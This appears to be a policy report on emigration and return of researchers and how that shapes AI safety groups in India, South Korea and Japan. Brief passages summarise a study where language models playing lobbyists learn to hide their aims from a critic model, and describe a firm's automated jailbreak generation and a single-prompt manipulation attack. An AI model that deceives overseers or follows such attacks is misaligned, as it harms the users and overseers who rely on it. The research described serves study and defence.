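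The study has two limits that matter to governments that want to copy the programme. People who accepted may already have been keener to run their own group than those who stayed abroad, and matching by university and field can't remove that difference. The study also compared returnees with emigrants, not with scientists who had never left China. A young professor already in Daejeon might do just as well as a returnee if South Korea gave her the same grant.

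### Letting people go and getting them back

The Korea Chamber of Commerce report argues that South Korea should promote the movement of talent in both directions instead of only trying to stop departures. By its figures, researchers already come and go in nearly equal proportions, with 2.85 percent leaving for jobs abroad and 2.64 percent arriving. It puts the cost of losing one graduate at about 555 million won, counting public spending on education and lost tax revenue. But the government recovers much of the tax revenue if the graduate returns after a few years, so the full cost applies only to those who leave permanently.

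The doctoral survey supports this argument. Around four in five respondents who planned to go abroad wanted a postdoctoral post, which is normally temporary. Song Seung-won, a researcher on the study, told Yoon that leaving was part of building a research career, and that policy should focus on bringing people back afterwards. This makes sense for a young field such as safety, because a Korean student may be unable to find an experienced supervisor at home.

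But circulation depends on people returning, and there are signs that fewer will. Shin reports that fewer Koreans are studying abroad and that those overseas have become less inclined to come home. Yoon reports that, among new doctoral graduates planning to go abroad, the share whose main reason was overseas employment rose from 6.1 percent in 2018 to 12 percent in 2025. Someone with a permanent job abroad has less reason to look for work in Korea than a postdoc whose contract is about to end.

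Choi also favours circulation, and his proposals would help retention too. He wants institutions to let researchers hold two posts at once. He also wants them to let researchers retire later, because scholars over 60 struggle to take on doctoral students and may accept offers abroad. Seoul National University and POSTECH have raised their retirement age from 65 to 70. Joint posts could let a researcher at a Western lab supervise students in South Korea without resigning, if her employer agreed. Contract length matters more for younger returnees. A postdoc who learned to test language models in London and returned to a two-year job would probably be looking for work again before her first doctoral student finished.

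## Economic and historical studies of emigration and return

Economists have mostly studied what emigration does to the people who stay behind. Rigorous evidence began to appear only in the 2000s, according to *Brain drain or brain gain* (2025), a policy brief from LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg. Studies since then have covered nurses, software engineers, inventors and scientists, but not AI safety researchers. How far their findings apply to AI safety depends largely on how quickly the field can train new people, and its training is slow and relies on a small number of supervisors.

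### The brain-gain model

In the brain-gain model, the chance of earning an American salary makes a degree more valuable, so more young people study. Because only some of them manage to leave, the country can end up with more educated people than it would have had if nobody could emigrate.

Call the share of a generation that gets an education *e*, and the fraction of those people who leave *p*. The educated people who stay make up *e*(1 − *p*) of the original generation, and everyone who stays makes up 1 − *ep*. The educated share of those at home is therefore

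*e*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *ep*)

Suppose 10 percent of people would study if nobody could leave, and 20 percent of graduates emigrate once they can. The table shows the results for a generation of 1,000 people.

| Share who study | Graduates | Graduates who leave | Graduates at home | Everyone at home | Educated share at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (nobody responds) | 100 | 20 | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |
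| 12% | 120 | 24 | 96 | 976 | 9.8% |
| 14% | 140 | 28 | 112 | 972 | 11.5% |

If the prospect of leaving raises the share who study to 12 percent, the country loses slightly, because the educated share of those who remain falls from 10 percent to 9.8. If it raises the share who study to 14 percent, the country gains. The educated share at home returns to 10 percent when about 12.2 percent study, but the number of graduates at home doesn't recover until 12.5 percent do, because emigration also shrinks the population. The number of graduates matters more to a research field than their share of the population.

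If a share *p* of the people a country trains leaves, the country has to train 1/(1 − *p*) times as many people as it otherwise would to keep the same number at home. South Korea has 23 percent of its NeurIPS authors abroad, so the prospect of leaving would need to have raised training by about 30 percent to make up for the loss. If 62 percent of a group leaves, training would have to rise to 2.6 times its former level.

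For a country to gain, leaving has to be uncertain, since it gains nothing if everyone who trains gets a visa. Universities also have to be able to teach the extra students, and those who stay need jobs that use what they learned.

### Nurses and software engineers

*Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies designed to identify causal effects and concludes that opportunities to emigrate often increase the number of educated people at home.

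In these studies, the clearest case of emigration leading more people to train at home is Filipino nurses. The United States expanded its visas for foreign nurses between 2000 and 2006. In those years 26,835 Filipino nurses moved there and 113,775 new ones qualified in the Philippines, a net gain of 86,940. That figure overstates the effect, because it includes people who would have trained anyway and doesn't subtract nurses who retired or moved to other countries. A more careful estimate, which compared groups more and less affected by the visa expansion, found nine newly licensed nurses for each additional one who left.

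The evidence from India is about the software industry. When the United States relaxed its cap on H-1B visas, more Indians learned computer science. Khanna and Morales estimate that a 10 percent rise in what Indians earned in the United States increased IT employment in India by 5.8 percent. Some workers who returned when their visas expired also helped bring software production to India.

These results probably hold for nursing and software, though the review isn't entirely independent of them because Khanna and Caroline Theoharides, who co-wrote the software and nursing studies, also co-wrote the review. Yang, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *International Migration*, cover the same debate, but all six authors also worked on the 2025 review, so their paper shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

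Private colleges in the Philippines could respond by opening or enlarging nursing programmes within a few years. India's most selective colleges could not expand in the same way. Around 450,000 people took the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology in 2010, competing for fewer than 10,000 places. More applicants hoping to work in California would only have led to more rejections, so India's extra programmers must have trained mostly at other colleges, which could add places.

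Nursing enrolment also fell when American visas became scarcer. If the recent H-1B changes make a job in America seem less likely, fewer Indians may study computer science. India could then keep a larger share of a smaller number of graduates.

### India's top exam scorers

The strongest students emigrate far more often than other graduates, but the brain-gain model treats all graduates as equal. In *Top Talent, Elite Colleges, and Migration*, Choudhury, Ganguli and Gaulé (2023) used exam results from 2010 that had unexpectedly become public. They searched LinkedIn, alumni yearbooks and other sources for what 2,470 of the highest scorers were doing up to eight years later.

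Nine of the top ten had left India, along with 62 percent of the top 100 and 36 percent of the top 1,000. About 34 percent of the whole sample had left. The study found no career history for 11 percent and counted them as still in India. If all of them had emigrated, the overall share would be about 45 percent.

Most of those who left went to graduate school, but usually not for a doctorate. Of the whole sample, 16 percent left for a master's degree, 9 percent for a job and 9 percent, only about 212 people, for a doctorate. Some of those with a master's degree will have gone into research later, but many probably became engineers or managers. Exam scores at 18 are also an imperfect guide to who becomes a good researcher. The study ends in 2018, so it misses anyone who came home after a long doctorate.

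A brain-gain response can't easily replace these people. More teenagers may prepare for the exam, and the average standard may rise, but the size of the top 100 is fixed. If safety groups need founders of that calibre, India starts with 38 of the 100 at home.

Choudhury and colleagues also tested whether the college itself affects emigration by comparing people with the same exam score who had gone to different institutions. Students at the five oldest Indian Institutes of Technology were 5.3 percentage points more likely to leave for a doctorate than those who had studied elsewhere, of whom 4.2 percent did so. The groups showed no clear difference in departures for jobs or master's degrees. Students who already wanted a career abroad may have preferred the famous institutes, so the comparison could overstate the effect.

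The renaming of an engineering college provides a better test. The college, at Banaras Hindu University, became an Indian Institute of Technology in 2012 without changing its staff or curriculum. Students who had enrolled under the old name graduated with the new one on their degrees. The study found that the share leaving for graduate school within five years, which was 14.1 percent before the change, rose by 5.4 percentage points after allowing for an existing upward trend.

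Governments that hope to keep researchers by building prestigious institutions face a difficulty, because a famous name on a degree helps foreign universities recognise good applicants. A new Indian institute for AI safety could train more people in the field but also make it easier for the best of them to leave.

Emigrants also seem to help others follow them. Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) students were about 30 percent more likely to choose an American computer science department for each professor there who had attended the same IIT. That estimate comes from only 39 students, and no such pattern appeared for professors from other IITs.

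### What emigrants pass back

Emigrants can also send home knowledge that nobody there has yet. They pass it to people they trust, who may be easier to reach because they share a language or went to the same college. Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues (2011) modeled this idea and tested it on Indian patents in *Brain drain or brain bank?*

In their model, an inventor in India has a baseline chance of learning from any foreign inventor. The chance is higher by a proportion *c* if the other inventor also works in India, and by a proportion *d* if the other inventor belongs to the Indian diaspora. When an inventor emigrates, everyone she leaves behind has a diaspora contact in place of a local one. India also loses whatever she would have learned and used at home.

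Emigration increases the total knowledge reaching inventors in India only if *d* is greater than roughly 1 + 2*c* + *Z*/*N*, where *Z* is the number of foreign inventors and *N* is the number of Indian inventors at home and abroad. This condition is demanding because, even if working in the same country made no difference and the foreign inventors were ignored, an emigrant would have to be more than twice as good a source of knowledge as an ordinary foreigner.

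To estimate *c* and *d*, Agrawal and colleagues took 831 American patents, applied for between 1981 and 2000, whose inventors all lived in India. A citation to an earlier patent is a rough sign that knowledge passed from one inventor to another. For each cited patent, they looked for another from the same year and technical field that the Indian inventors had not cited. If location and ethnicity made no difference, patents by inventors living in India and patents by inventors of Indian ethnicity would each be as common among the cited patents as among the uncited ones.

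Working in India raised the chance of a citation by 81 percent, while belonging to the diaspora raised it by 14 percent. By the model's measure, emigration reduces a colleague's usefulness from 1.81 times that of a foreigner to 1.14 times, a drop of more than a third.

The study identified the diaspora by surname. Some of those inventors will have had no ties to India, so the study probably understates the diaspora effect. Even if the true figure were twice as high, it would still be well below 81 percent. The local advantage was slightly larger for the newer patents, so better communications had not narrowed the gap by the late 1990s.

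#### Computing and the most important patents

Two results in the study are more favourable to emigration. In computing and communications, location gave an advantage of about 12 percent and the diaspora about 16 percent, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero. Indian software inventors may already have been drawing on ideas from around the world. This is the closest field to AI in the study, but the estimates are based on 105 patents.

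The diaspora mattered much more for India's most influential patents. Among those with at least 12 later citations, the diaspora raised the chance of a citation by 102 percent, compared with 35 percent for location. That is still below the model's threshold, which is about 170 percent with *c* at 0.35, before counting foreign inventors. The group contains just 38 patents. Agrawal and colleagues take the result as a reason to hesitate before concluding that a diaspora never leaves the home country better off.

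On the other hand, those who later emigrated had been unusually productive. Their patents averaged about 18 citations, compared with just over two for those who stayed. Future emigrants produced only 22 patents, so one or two very successful inventions could account for much of the difference. Still, the difference fits the exam data, in which people with higher scores were more likely to leave.

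Inventors in India who worked for a multinational were especially likely to cite members of the diaspora who worked for the same company abroad. Once the study accounted for this, the remaining diaspora effect was no longer statistically significant. A researcher in an American lab's Bengaluru office might therefore learn much more from Indian colleagues in California than a doctoral student elsewhere in the city would.

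#### Why another study finds a gain

*The global race for talent* (Prato, 2025) reports a more positive result, based on patents by inventors who moved between the European Union and the United States. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Galt’s Gulch for Talent* (2025), migrants patented 33 percent more per year after moving, and their collaborators in the home country patented 16 percent more. The two groups kept working together, though less often than before.

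Prato's 16 percent applies to people who had already invented something with the emigrant, while the Indian study by Agrawal and colleagues covered anyone who shared a background with the emigrant, most of whom had probably never met them. Both could be right if emigrants help old colleagues and do little for strangers.

When a professor leaves a university, her old colleagues (her co-authors and senior doctoral students) might gain from introductions to a lab in London. The students who would have joined her group the next year have no such tie to her, and may not know that she taught there.

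For the home country to benefit, the gain for collaborators must also exceed the loss of the emigrant's own work. If everyone produced one patent a year and each collaborator's output rose by 16 percent, this would take seven collaborators. An established professor might have that many active collaborators, but a young researcher who is one of two people in the country working on a topic won't.

Prato then used the results to simulate policies. A European tax cut large enough to end the brain drain would raise the EU's productivity growth by 3 percent over the first 25 years but lower it by 3 percent in the long run. Europe would have more inventors, but they would learn less from America. These changes are small and relative to the existing growth rate, so a 3 percent fall might take it from 1.5 percent a year to about 1.46. Doubling the H-1B programme would raise long-run growth by 4 percent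 in both the US and the EU, although European innovation would fall at first, according to Microeconomic Insights' *What happens when inventors migrate?*

The initial loss may matter more for safety research than for a whole economy, because safety researchers who hope to influence how people build AI during the next decade can't count on benefits that arrive after 25 years.

### Working for a returnee

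The best Indian evidence that returnees can pass on knowledge face to face comes from *Return migration and geography of innovation in MNEs* (Choudhury, 2016), a study of 1,315 employees at the Indian research centre of a large American technology firm. New graduates could not choose their managers, because fixed personnel rules assigned some to managers who had returned from abroad and others to managers who had not.

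Employees who reported to returnees filed disproportionately more US patents. Without the fixed rules, the reason could simply have been that returnees picked the best recruits. There was also some evidence that the returnees connected their staff to the company's headquarters, which would have helped the staff learn what the firm already knew.

Part of that advantage may depend on the returnee staying with the same employer. A manager who moves from Seattle to her company's Hyderabad office can still call her old team. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras keeps her skills and friendships but loses access to unreleased models and internal results.

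Batista and colleagues describe similar effects in universities. When an African scientist trained in the United States went home, colleagues who had never emigrated published 12 percent more. Foreign scientists on Fulbright fellowships, which require them to go home, received 90 percent more citations in their own countries than a comparison group. But among top school students from Pacific countries, returnees had no greater research impact than similar people who had never left, and their distinct contribution was bringing in knowledge from abroad.

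The African result is probably the best guide to how one returning safety researcher might affect a department. Colleagues who already work on machine learning might publish a little more and perhaps take up safety questions. But a 12 percent increase in papers from existing staff is not the same as a new research group, which also needs students, money and permanent posts.

### How South Korea founded KIST

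The best-known Korean case is the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST), which South Korea founded in February 1966, when income per head was about $130 a year. American aid helped pay for it, after Presidents Park Chung-hee and Lyndon Johnson reached an agreement in 1965. Battelle, an American research organisation, advised on how to run it.

The institute's first head, the metallurgist Choi Hyung-sup, had earned his doctorate in Minnesota. He travelled to the United States and Europe to interview Korean scientists, and recruited an initial group of 18. He looked for people who wanted to solve problems for Korean industry, and discouraged those who mainly sought academic fame.

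By most accounts, KIST paid its recruits about three times as much as a professor at a national university, and some earned more than the country's president. They also received housing, moving expenses and help with their children's schooling, and had new laboratories to work in. A special law gave the institute public money without the usual government audits. President Park's personal support protected the arrangement when professors complained about the salaries.

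KIST paid its 18 recruits perhaps a third of what an American employer would have offered, a wider gap than today's. They came anyway, which suggests that a country doesn't have to match foreign pay if it offers enough of the other things researchers want. The 18 may also have been unusually eager to go home and willing to accept less.

At the time, KIST's salaries put its scientists near the top of Korean society, and it could offer stable posts in a growing organisation. Public institutes now pay poorly and hire mostly on temporary contracts.

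Staying in America has also become easier. In 1965 Congress abolished the national quotas that had limited immigration from Asia, but the change took full effect only in 1968. Many Korean scientists in 1966 couldn't assume they would be able to stay, whereas about half of those who earn American doctorates now stay.

AI safety research also differs from the work at KIST, where researchers adapted technology that was already well understood in richer countries. Much of that technology was in textbooks, patents and machines that Korean companies could buy. Safety researchers study systems that change every few months, and foreign companies own the most capable ones. High salaries and free housing wouldn't solve that problem.

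Choi recruited scientists to KIST as a group, so each one who went home could expect to find colleagues. This approach would be easy to copy. South Korea's current schemes mostly make awards to individuals, who may find that nobody else in their department works on the same subject.

Historians can't say how many of KIST's scientists would have returned to South Korea without it, because there is no proper comparison group. The country's rapid growth created good jobs for engineers within a decade or so, and those jobs might have drawn many of the scientists back anyway.

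### When the teachers leave

The patent studies count inventors, but a research field also loses teachers when people leave. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) measured the effect on students when AI professors left North American universities for industry. Most of these professors didn't emigrate, but for a student who needs a supervisor, a professor who joins Google in the same city is nearly as unavailable as one who moves abroad.

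One study found 211 departures of AI professors from universities between 2004 and 2018, with the annual number rising from one in the first year to 40 in each of the last two. Of these professors, 149 joined companies and 62 founded their own. Seventy kept some connection with their university. The study compared the share of each university's AI professors who had left with the number of its graduates who later started AI companies.

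A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured professors four to six years before students graduated reduced the number of students who later founded AI companies by nearly 5 percent. Those founders raised about 20 percent ($1.66 million) less in early funding. The effects were stronger for students with a master's or doctorate, and when the departing professors worked on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems.

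Professors' departures one to three years before students graduated had no clear effect on those students. By then most students had already had a chance to learn from the professor. Students who arrived after the departure were harmed, which suggests that the effect of losing a teacher is delayed. If a Korean university loses its only safety supervisor in 2026, the number of trained graduates might not fall noticeably until about 2030.

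Gofman and Jin tested several other explanations, and lost teaching remained the most plausible cause. The affected universities enrolled as many winners of prestigious doctoral fellowships as before, which suggests that the best students did not go elsewhere after hearing that famous professors had left. A local economic slump was an unlikely cause, because 87 percent of the founders started their companies in a different city. A general decline of the universities was also unlikely, because their graduates founded as many other IT companies as before.

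The results measure start-ups, not research. The average university in the sample produced two AI founders every three years, so a 5 percent fall amounts to one fewer founder every few decades. The effect on doctoral theses could be larger, because students normally need a professor to earn a doctorate but not to start a company. It could also be smaller if other professors in the department took over supervision.

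That kind of cover depends on having colleagues in the same field. The universities in the study had an average of seven AI professors, so one departure removed about 14 percent of the AI faculty at an average university. A department with only one safety supervisor loses all its safety supervision when that person leaves.

### A field with few supervisors

Brain gain could occur among people trying to enter safety research. The chance of a job at a frontier lab may lead an Indian student to spend a year learning to test language models, and most people who prepare this way won't get such a job. MATS, for example, rejects most of its applicants, but many of those it rejects have probably acquired useful skills, much as many Filipino nurses trained for American jobs and then stayed in the Philippines. Online courses and open models let more people prepare this way without more professors.

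Doctoral training can't expand as easily. Suppose a country has four safety supervisors, each of whom accepts two students a year, and 40 people apply for the eight places. If hopes of a foreign career raise applications to 60, the country still trains only eight students, and that number falls to six if one supervisor emigrates.

A supervisor's departure therefore harms a small field far more than a graduate's, and the field can survive heavy emigration of graduates if a few supervisors stay. If a professor trains 20 doctoral students over a career and 16 emigrate, the field survives at home as long as one of the other four becomes a supervisor. If the professor instead leaves after training two students, each with the same 80 percent chance of emigrating, there is a 64 percent chance that both will go too, leaving nobody to train new students.

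This also makes the averages in the economic studies less reassuring. Batista and colleagues report that, across 53 African countries, higher emigration of doctors and nurses did not substantially reduce their numbers at home. They attribute shortages in remote areas mainly to poor living and working conditions. Indian and Korean universities may likewise lack safety researchers mostly because they have few posts for them, and if so, stopping emigration would achieve little. But a national health system has thousands of doctors, and gains and losses among them tend to even out.

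Chance matters much more in a very small field. If each supervisor has a 20 percent chance of emigrating over some period, a field of 2,000 will lose close to 400 of them, while a field with only one has a 20 percent chance of disappearing. That chance falls to 4 percent with two supervisors and to less than 0.2 percent with four, if they decide independently. Colleagues often leave for the same reasons, so the real risk is higher, but it still falls as the group grows. A local group would be much more likely to survive with four returnees at one university than with four at separate universities, where each departure would end a group.

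## Case histories of safety groups and their founders

Thirteen safety groups in India, South Korea and Japan have enough of a public record to try to trace who founded them and where the founders trained. Returnees founded or co-founded four of them, three in India and one in Japan. South Korea has no confirmed case, but for three of its five groups there is no information on where the founder trained.

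### Choosing and sorting the groups

The thirteen groups include each country's national safety institute, as well as university groups that describe their work as safety, alignment, reliability or responsible AI, or whose directors attended the launch of a national institute. The rest are companies and non-profits with safety among their stated aims. One of them has closed. The list does not cover every group, and would miss a professor with two students working on safety and no web page about it.

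Some cases are borderline because Indian institutions usually prefer the term "responsible AI", which also covers bias, privacy and law. Two Indian non-profits, Digital Futures Lab and Karya, won a place in a government programme on safe AI, but their project tackles gender bias in agricultural AI (Press Information Bureau, 2025), so they are not among the thirteen. We found no independent Indian group with a clearer focus on safety.

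This section sorts founders into four categories: returnees, people who never left, foreign residents, and emigrants working from abroad. Founders are counted as never having left if they have no foreign training on record. This may misclassify some returnees, such as someone with three degrees from Seoul and an unrecorded year as a visiting researcher in California. Governments founded the national institutes, so for those this section uses the first head's training where it is known.

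None of the thirteen groups has a founder known to be an emigrant working from abroad. A search that starts from Asian institutions could easily miss such a group, which might be a charity registered in America or a network of mentors who meet online.

### A returnee at IIT Madras

Balaraman Ravindran heads the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. According to his official CV, *Professor Balaraman Ravindran* (IIT Madras), he earned his first degree in Madurai in 1993 and a research master's at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru in 1996. He received his doctorate from the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, in 2004 and joined IIT Madras that February.

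Ravindran's adviser at Amherst was Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In his thesis, Ravindran studied when two decision problems are similar enough that a program can treat them as the same. When Sharma interviewed him for *Wizard of AI* (2018), he accepted the title of India's foremost expert on reinforcement learning, joking that he was the only one.

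CeRAI opened on 27 April 2023, nineteen years after Ravindran's return. Its first employee worked from the United States to help him write the proposal. The employee mentions AI safety among the centre's aims in *Research Scientist @ Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) Launched at IIT Madras* (2023). Google gave a million dollars and became the first top-tier member of the centre's consortium, according to Careers360's *IIT Madras establishes center for responsible AI; Google contributes USD 1 million*. Ericsson later joined as a research partner.

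CeRAI's website names about 20 staff and researchers, some of whom may have left, and its *Associate-Fellows* lists another 13 people from outside. The centre calls itself "virtual" in its *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance*, which suggests its professors hold their posts elsewhere in the institute.

#### An experiment on deceptive lobbyists

One of the centre's clearest pieces of safety research is *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024), which set two language models against each other in a simulated legislature. One model played a corporate lobbyist who proposes amendments that favour a particular company while hiding that purpose, and the other played a critic who tries to spot the deception.

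At first, the lobbyists had limited success against a strong critic. After simple verbal feedback, their deception rate rose by up to 40 percentage points. A test that gives a model only one attempt could therefore underestimate how deceptive it would be in use.

Four of the eight authors, including Ravindran, worked at IIT Madras, one at Princeton, one at Stanford, and two independently. Krishna Pillutla, now a principal investigator at CeRAI, is also a returnee. Schmidt Sciences' *Krishna Pillutla* traces his path from a bachelor's degree at IIT Bombay through Carnegie Mellon to a doctorate at the University of Washington.

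Much of the centre's other work is about policy. CeRAI has published a framework for reporting AI incidents and a study of app-based workers in India, and ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* (2026) describes a working paper on consumer law. Only part of the staff would count as safety researchers in the narrow sense.

#### What his return changed

Ravindran's return from America in 2004 mattered because he built up reinforcement learning at IIT Madras, led its data science centre from 2017 and then founded CeRAI. If he had stayed away, another professor might have opened a similar centre, perhaps later, but India had few people with his background.

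It is less clear that Ravindran needed to leave India, because he had learned the subject there. His master's adviser at IISc, Sathiya Keerthi, agreed to read up on reinforcement learning in order to supervise him. The two then wrote a survey of the field that became popular and, by Sharma's account, helped Ravindran get into Amherst. With a doctorate from IISc, he might have ended up in much the same job. At Amherst he gained Barto's supervision and did the thesis work that other specialists still know him for.

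Some of the methods he brought home are now used in safety research. CeRAI's *Safe AI* lists projects on safe and explainable reinforcement learning and on keeping humans involved so that they can verify what a system has learned. These projects are better evidence of the effect of his return than his title as head of the centre, because they connect what he studied abroad with what the group does.

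The evidence on money and co-authors is weaker. Google and Ericsson do a lot of business in India and might have paid for a centre at IIT Madras whoever ran it. No record links the Princeton and Stanford co-authors to Ravindran's time in Amherst.

He told Sharma that he had wanted since he was five to be a teacher, like his mother and grandfather, and that he looked for jobs after his doctorate and found an opening in Madras. Safety was not his reason for returning, so a government scheme to recruit safety researchers in 2004 would not have targeted him.

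Ravindran has since supervised 12 completed doctorates and 46 research master's degrees, and another 10 doctorates are in progress. By 2018, several of his students had left to work for companies such as Google and Microsoft, and one was in Montreal studying under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Ravindran said it was hard to keep people in universities, and that academics were drawn to companies more by access to data than by pay. His return gave India a supervisor for two decades, but it also supplied foreign universities and companies with well-trained applicants.

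### A company that grew out of a Seoul doctoral programme

AIM Intelligence, a Seoul company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, started in 2024. WowTale (2024) reports that its founding team, led by Sangyoon Yoo, came from Seoul National University's combined master's and doctoral programme in electrical and information engineering. There is no record of a returnee among the founders.

The company's first product automated red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws. The software generates prompts that trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, which human testers would otherwise have to write themselves. The company soon added a second product that detects and blocks attacks on systems already in use.

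AIM Intelligence's early funding came from South Korea. D2SF, the start-up investment arm of the internet company NAVER, found the team through a campus competition in the first half of 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *NAVER D2SF Makes New Investment in AI Security Startup AIM Intelligence*. Mashup Ventures had provided seed funding by September 2024, and D2SF invested in 2026.

#### Research by student interns

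AIM Intelligence announced two papers at the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. One presents REPBEND, a method that changes how a model represents harmful requests internally. Many other defences filter what users type or what the model answers, and REPBEND makes a cleverly worded prompt that gets past such a filter less likely to work.

The other paper shows that an attacker can compress a long manipulative conversation into a single prompt. Junwoo Ha of the University of Seoul and Hyunjun Kim of KAIST led the work while interning at the company, whose founders had come straight from graduate school.

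AIM Intelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, says it has more than 15 publications at leading conferences. Its count doesn't separate papers it led from papers it contributed to, but even half as many would be a lot for such a young company.

A young researcher can probably start in red teaming sooner than in most parts of safety research, because the attacks are written in ordinary language and anyone can download open models to practise on. Ravindran had no such advantage in the mid-1990s, when even his adviser had to learn his field from scratch. Going abroad probably matters more for work that depends on years of close supervision or on access to unreleased systems than for topics that people can now learn from public papers and models.

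#### Links abroad without a returnee

AIM Intelligence has many foreign contacts, but those on record came after its founding. It worked with foreign partners on its research, and in 2025 it won a $100,000 prize at GITEX, a technology fair in Dubai. The company also says that OpenAI introduced it at a developer event as OpenAI's only local safety partner in the Asia-Pacific region. If so, a group of graduates from Seoul formed the kind of working relationship with a frontier lab that a returnee might have been expected to bring home.

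Returnees may still have helped indirectly. Many South Koreans with American doctorates go home, so the founders' professors in Seoul may have trained in America. None of the company histories names the professors, so although the case shows that a group can start without a returnee among its founders, it leaves open whether this one could have started in a country without returnees.

Customers also influence what AIM Intelligence studies. It has tested models for LG, and Yoo told Startup Recipe that he wants to build an AI security infrastructure company. Fewer banks and carmakers will pay for research into whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test than will pay to stop attacks on their chatbots.

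### The other groups

The table covers the remaining eleven groups. Start dates are approximate where the record gives only the first sign of activity.

| Group and start | Founder or first head | Path | Staff or members | Safety work | Brought from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **India** | | | | | |
| Precog, IIIT Hyderabad (date unknown) | Ponnurangam Kumaraguru; doctorate from Carnegie Mellon | Returnee | Unknown | Restoring safety after fine-tuning | Security and privacy methods |
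| Pruthi's group, IISc (by early 2024) | Danish Pruthi; doctorate from Carnegie Mellon | Returnee | Unknown | Editing and de-biasing trained models | Interpretability methods; later an American fellowship |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute (by early 2025) | Government; head unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Projects at partner institutions | Unknown |
| **South Korea** | | | | | |
| AI Safety Institute, ETRI (November 2024) | Kim Myuhng-joo; three degrees from Seoul National University | No foreign training on record | 8 at opening; plan for about 30 | Safety framework for AI | Nothing on record |
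| KAIST AI Research Institute (date unknown) | Founder unknown; Oh Hye-yeon was director in 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI Reliability Research Center, Seoul National University (date unknown) | Founder unknown; Lee Eun-joo was director in 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AiX Lab, Gyeongsang National University (August 2019) | Training unknown | Unknown | 4 master's students | Formal guarantees for AI systems | Unknown |
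| **Japan** | | | | | |
| AI Safety Institute (February 2024) | Government; head's training unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| ALIGN (by June 2024) | Co-founder Ryota Kanai; doctorate from Utrecht | Returnee | More than 290 community members in 2025 | Review of the mathematics of learning | Research training; link with Conjecture unproven |
| AI Safety Tokyo (January 2023) | Blaine William Rogers; training unknown | Foreign resident | No full-time staff; 13 regulars | Seminars and two conferences | Unknown |
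| AI Industry Foundation (closed) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Seminars for business people | Unknown |

#### India

Kumaraguru is a returnee who came to safety from a neighbouring field. He worked at IIIT Hyderabad, where he met the Carnegie Mellon professor Raj Reddy, and began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2004. At Carnegie Mellon, according to IIT Madras, he worked on tools against phishing, fake messages that trick people into giving away passwords. The research led to a company, Wombat Security Technologies, but he disliked industry and returned to India for a post at IIIT Delhi. He founded the group Precog, which originally reflected his interest in privacy and social media and is now at IIIT Hyderabad.

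Precog now lists projects on alignment, interpretability and removing information from trained models. One is about what happens when AI systems supervise one another. If two models have similar weaknesses, the supervisor may miss the mistakes the other is likely to make, so adding a second model gives less protection than it appears to. Kumaraguru's background in security suits this work, though his students may have contributed as much as he did to the change of subject.

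Pruthi's current research is more directly connected to his training abroad. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the interpretability of deep learning, and his group at IISc now works on controlling trained models, for example by editing them or reducing their biases. He also won foreign funding through an AI2050 Early Career Fellowship from the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. He was the only one of that round's 19 fellows chosen from India, according to IISc's *Dr. Danish awarded the Schmidt AI2050 Early Career Fellowship!* (2024). Pillutla won the same fellowship in 2025.

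These fellowships go to individuals, so they are better evidence than Google's gift that returnees bring in money. But they reward research records, and the published lists of winners don't show how many researchers without foreign training applied.

The Indian groups also overlap. IIT Madras' *Ponnurangam Kumaraguru (PK)* lists him as a fellow of CeRAI, and the two institutions teach a joint course on responsible and safe AI. The course gives students in Hyderabad and Madras access to more than one supervisor's expertise. The overlap also means that CeRAI and Precog aren't wholly separate evidence, since one may have encouraged the other to work on safety.

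The national institute has no single founder. The government agency NeGD (2025) describes it as a hub that works through universities and companies, with eight projects selected in the first round. IndiaAI, the government programme behind it, later invited institutions to host "cells" to do the technical work. Project leaders at these institutions may have returned from abroad, but no list showing their training was found.

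Whether India's AI Safety Institute exists depends partly on what counts as an institute. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that the government had established it. A week later, an opinion article, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), called for India to create one. Both make sense if the institute is mainly a network of projects and not yet a laboratory with its own testing staff. Ravindran and Joshi's *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026) likewise argues that India still needs experts whose daily job is to measure and inspect AI systems.

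#### South Korea

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 as a follow-up to the AI summit that Seoul had hosted in May, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). Its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, was a professor at Seoul Women's University. MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024) reports that he earned all three of his degrees at Seoul National University.

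The institute is part of ETRI, a large public institute for electronics and telecommunications, which lent it eight people at the start. Asia Business Daily reported a plan to expand to 18 people by January 2025 and eventually to about 30. KIST recruited its first scientists from abroad in the 1960s, but the ETRI institute could draw on engineers already working for the state.

Some of those engineers came from other fields. SCAI's *Taewhi Lee* (2025) profiles the lead researcher on the institute's safety framework. The researcher's bachelor's degree and doctorate are also from Seoul National University, and their stated interests are large-scale data processing and database queries. A public institute can therefore staff safety work by moving people from nearby fields, though they may need time to learn the new one.

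ETRI's work on testing is older than the safety institute. In 2026, ETRI announced that its researchers had established an international standard for testing AI systems after more than five years, so they must have started well before the Seoul summit. Developing such standards suits an organisation with permanent staff, and it offers a route into safety that doesn't depend on a returning professor. The announcement doesn't describe the researchers' careers, however, so some of them may have trained abroad.

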